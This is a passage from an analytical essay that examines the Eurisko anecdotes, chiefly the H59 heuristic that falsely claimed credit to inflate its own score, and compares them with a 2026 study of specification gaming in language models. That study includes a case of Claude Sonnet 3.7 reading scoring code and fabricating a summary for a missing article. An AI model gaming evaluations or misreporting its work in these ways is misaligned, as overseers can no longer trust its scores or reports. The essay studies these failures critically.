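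H59 is an attractive example here because it seems to be a real case. It is also fairly mild, since H59 fed false information to the procedure for awarding Worth without changing the procedure itself. Lenat's paragraph is enough to support the modest claim that an evaluation can go wrong when the system being evaluated can write to the records the evaluation uses.

One report can't establish the stronger claim some writers want, that a system able to edit its evaluation *will* corrupt it. Eurisko's other heuristics had the same access as H59, but Lenat describes only one that misused it. The March 1981 log adds a little support for the claim, since it records an ordinary edit that raised the Worth of a copied heuristic that was no better than the original.

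A better argument for "will" doesn't need H59 at all. Suppose that one in every thousand new heuristics happens to claim credit it hasn't earned, and that each new heuristic is an independent chance. The probability of getting at least one among *n* new heuristics is:

1 − 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>

If each new heuristic had a one-in-a-thousand chance of claiming false credit, the chance of getting at least one that did would be 63% among 1,000 heuristics and 95% among 3,000. One is enough to cause trouble if the program also rewards false credit and runs high-scoring heuristics more often. The one-in-a-thousand rate is invented, but a lower rate would only make the wait longer. The argument requires a program that produces many variants and doesn't check how they earned their scores. If Lenat had made up H59, the argument would lose a memorable illustration but would still hold.

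### How much did Eurisko improve itself?

Yudkowsky suggested that Eurisko was perhaps "the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built". *Let's reimplement EURISKO* repeated the phrase in 2009 when asking people to rebuild the program. The LessWrong wiki calls Eurisko one of the first recursively self-improving systems, meaning systems whose improvements help them make further improvements. Such systems matter for AI safety because, if each round of improvement made the next one larger or faster, a program could go from modest to extraordinary abilities in a short time.

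Eurisko did improve some of the ways it searched. While working on numbers, it found that multiplying was quick but computing all the factors of a number was slow. From this and similar cases, it produced the rule that it's usually worth looking for a fast method before using an inverse function even once. Lenat thought Eurisko would have run better with this rule from the beginning.

Eurisko had a similar success with simulated animals. When changes to two traits often appeared together in improved animals, it began to change both at once. One animal got thicker fur, more fat, whiter fur and smaller ears in a single generation. According to Lenat, the simulation made rapid progress with these rules and almost none with random changes, though he gives no figures. Eurisko also reorganised some of its own work. It once split its agenda for games into one for *Traveller* and one for everything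 else, then merged the two agendas some days later when it ran out of ideas for *Traveller*.

Eurisko's changes to its own control code always caused bugs. Lenat attributed this partly to the program's limited knowledge of programming and of how learning works. Eurisko also found no powerful heuristics specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat suggested that people had already explored those subjects too well, or that he had organised the program's mathematical knowledge too rigidly.

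A rough calculation shows how far this was from runaway improvement. Lenat gave Eurisko 50 heuristics for mathematics, and it added 11 valuable ones. If each valuable heuristic leads to an average of *r* others, and each of those leads to *r* more, the total eventually reaches:

50 ÷ (1 − *r*), as long as *r* is less than 1

A total of 61 gives an *r* of about 0.18. Growth would continue without limit only if *r* were at least 1. The true figure might be higher, because a longer run could have produced more heuristics, or lower, because Lenat's interventions and the program's other heuristics probably helped.

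People also made the largest known improvement to the mathematical heuristics. Lenat and two colleagues, Woody Bledsoe and Herbert Simon, condensed most of AM's 243 heuristics into the 50 that Eurisko started with.

Yudkowsky's description is defensible, particularly because he qualifies it with "perhaps". Eurisko could have been the most sophisticated of a few primitive systems and still have been primitive, so the description doesn't imply that it was close to taking off. His worry that a new Eurisko could be dangerous needs much more support than the early accounts can provide.

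Eurisko's dependence on Lenat fits better with the economist Robin Hanson's side of his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. *Dreams of Autarky* (Hanson, 2008) argues that futurists overestimate how independent future technologies will be, and that a small group could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world only if its technology could advance rapidly without help from other fields. Hanson doesn't mention Eurisko there, but the program needed hand-typed concepts for each new subject and a person to review its work. Yudkowsky replied that AI naturally has "upward cliffs", discoveries that could let one project leave all the others behind. In that reply he argued from the nature of the technology, not from Lenat's results.

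Eurisko can't settle their disagreement. Lenat thought it failed partly because it was bad at programming. Recent AI models can write working programs from a description, so we may learn little about them from the limits of a 1982 program.

### What does Lenat's reviewing change?

Eurisko only proposed fleets, and Lenat decided what to enter and played the matches. The fleets therefore seem to support the argument that programs limited to giving advice can still surprise the people who use them, so keeping a program from acting directly doesn't remove all the risk.

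In a second example, microchip design, Lenat worked with an outside expert, the Stanford professor James Gibbons, who was to find ways to build any interesting design the program produced. Heuristics about symmetry soon led Eurisko to a simple device that computed two logical functions, NAND and OR, at the same time. The team made it the basic building block of its three-dimensional chips. Only about one in 500 plausible candidates was an interesting device.

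At that rate, the reviewer's accuracy matters a lot. Suppose a reviewer recognises every good design but also approves 1% of the others by mistake. Of 500 candidates, the reviewer would approve the one good design and about five bad ones, so most approved designs would be bad. These mistakes matter little when the next step is another simulation, as it was for the fleets, but they could matter a lot if someone were going to build the design or follow the advice straight away.

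Filtering also makes it harder to know where a surprising result came from. One commenter on *Let's reimplement EURISKO* was impressed by the program's "non-obvious solutions", but another suspected a "mechanical turk" more than a "clever hans". The Mechanical Turk was a chess-playing machine with a person hidden inside. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unconscious signals from its questioners. Clever Hans is the more useful comparison here, because the horse's owner was sincere. Lenat could also have been sincerely surprised by designs he had helped to produce by rewarding, each morning, the heuristics he liked.

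This may not explain everything. Lenat had never played TCS and started the program with a conventional fleet, so he had no obvious preference for small, unusual ships to pass on. But he could have come to prefer them once they began to win.

H59 is a better example of the risk than the fleets, because Lenat was excited by its score before he understood what H59 did. Someone with less time or curiosity might have accepted the score. The fleets show only that a reviewer can be pleased with a surprising design.

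### Does an illustration have to be true?

Someone might defend the retellings by saying that an illustration doesn't have to be evidence. Krakovna and colleagues begin their article with King Midas, who asks that everything he touches turn to gold and then finds he can't eat. Nobody objects that this never happened. H59 serves the same purpose if it helps a reader understand how a score can diverge from what it was supposed to measure.

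This defence is good enough for a talk or an introduction, provided the speaker doesn't rely on the story being true to persuade the audience. The Midas story illustrates what a bad wish would be like without being evidence that anyone has made one. But people tell the Eurisko stories partly because they are supposed to have happened.

The defence is weaker for a list. Krakovna and colleagues say their list "demonstrates the magnitude of the problem" and the number of ways a system can game an objective. They use the entries as evidence, so the entries should be accurate. Still, two faulty entries among about 60 do little to weaken the claim that systems can game objectives in many ways.

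It is harder to establish how common these failures are from the list, even if every entry is correct, because it leaves out the systems that did what people wanted. Sixty failures would be alarming among a hundred systems but might not be among a million. Krakovna and colleagues also say that the behaviours are common, which may well be true, but the list can't show this without the total number of systems. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues nonetheless cite the article by Krakovna and colleagues for the claim that such behaviour is common during training.

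### Recent experiments

The same 2026 paper's own experiments improve on a list because they measure how often models game a task when they have the chance. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built eight settings and tested mostly models released in 2025. In one setting, a model has to complete several tasks, each described in its own text file, but one file is empty. The model has information showing that a program will check only whether it has answered every task in roughly the right format. Submitting an acceptable answer to the missing task without mentioning the empty file counts as gaming.

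In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found that an article it was supposed to summarise was missing. It read the scoring code, saw that the code checked only the format, and made up a summary. Readers can see these steps in a transcript excerpt, whereas for H59 they have Lenat's description of what he worked out.

Every model gamed the task at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often and the two Claude models least often. Telling a model not to exploit the flaw, or allowing it to give up, substantially reduced the behaviour but didn't eliminate it.

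The researchers also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning, training that rewards successful answers and was used here to improve reasoning. Gaming was 32% to 170% more frequent after the training. These increases are relative, so a 170% rise would turn a rate of 10% into 27%. Some of the difference may come from ability, since the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough in a task to game it.

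These experiments also have weaknesses. The researchers made the flaws easy enough for even weaker models to exploit, and some of the settings are unrealistic. In one, a model answers a multiple-choice question after learning that a particular wrong answer will score highest. We therefore can't infer from the rates how often the same models misbehave in ordinary use. But the researchers have published the tests, so others can repeat them or build better ones.

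This supports the first argument, about loopholes, much more strongly than anything from Eurisko does. It supports the second, about tampering, less directly, because the settings mostly test whether a model will satisfy a flawed evaluation, not whether it will change one. On tampering, the paper cites two 2025 studies, by MacDiarmid and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, that linked rewarding models for gaming to other bad behaviour, including sabotage of oversight.

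Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues describe specification gaming as a fundamental challenge arising from reinforcement learning for reasoning. Eurisko had no such training and no neural network. It was made of hand-written rules and small edits to them. If H59 behaved as Lenat said, the old anecdote would show that a score can go wrong in much the same way in that kind of program, so replacing the training method might not be enough to prevent specification gaming.

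Lenat also had no safety argument to support in 1983. He was trying to persuade readers that Eurisko worked, yet he included a story in which its highest-rated heuristic was useless. He may have told it simply because it was a good story, but it wasn't an obvious one for him to invent.

H59 is unusually easy to understand. Once Lenat found out what it did, he could explain it in a sentence, without supposing that it wanted anything. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues have far better records of their models, but they find it hard to tell whether the trained models think more about getting a high score or only mention it more often.
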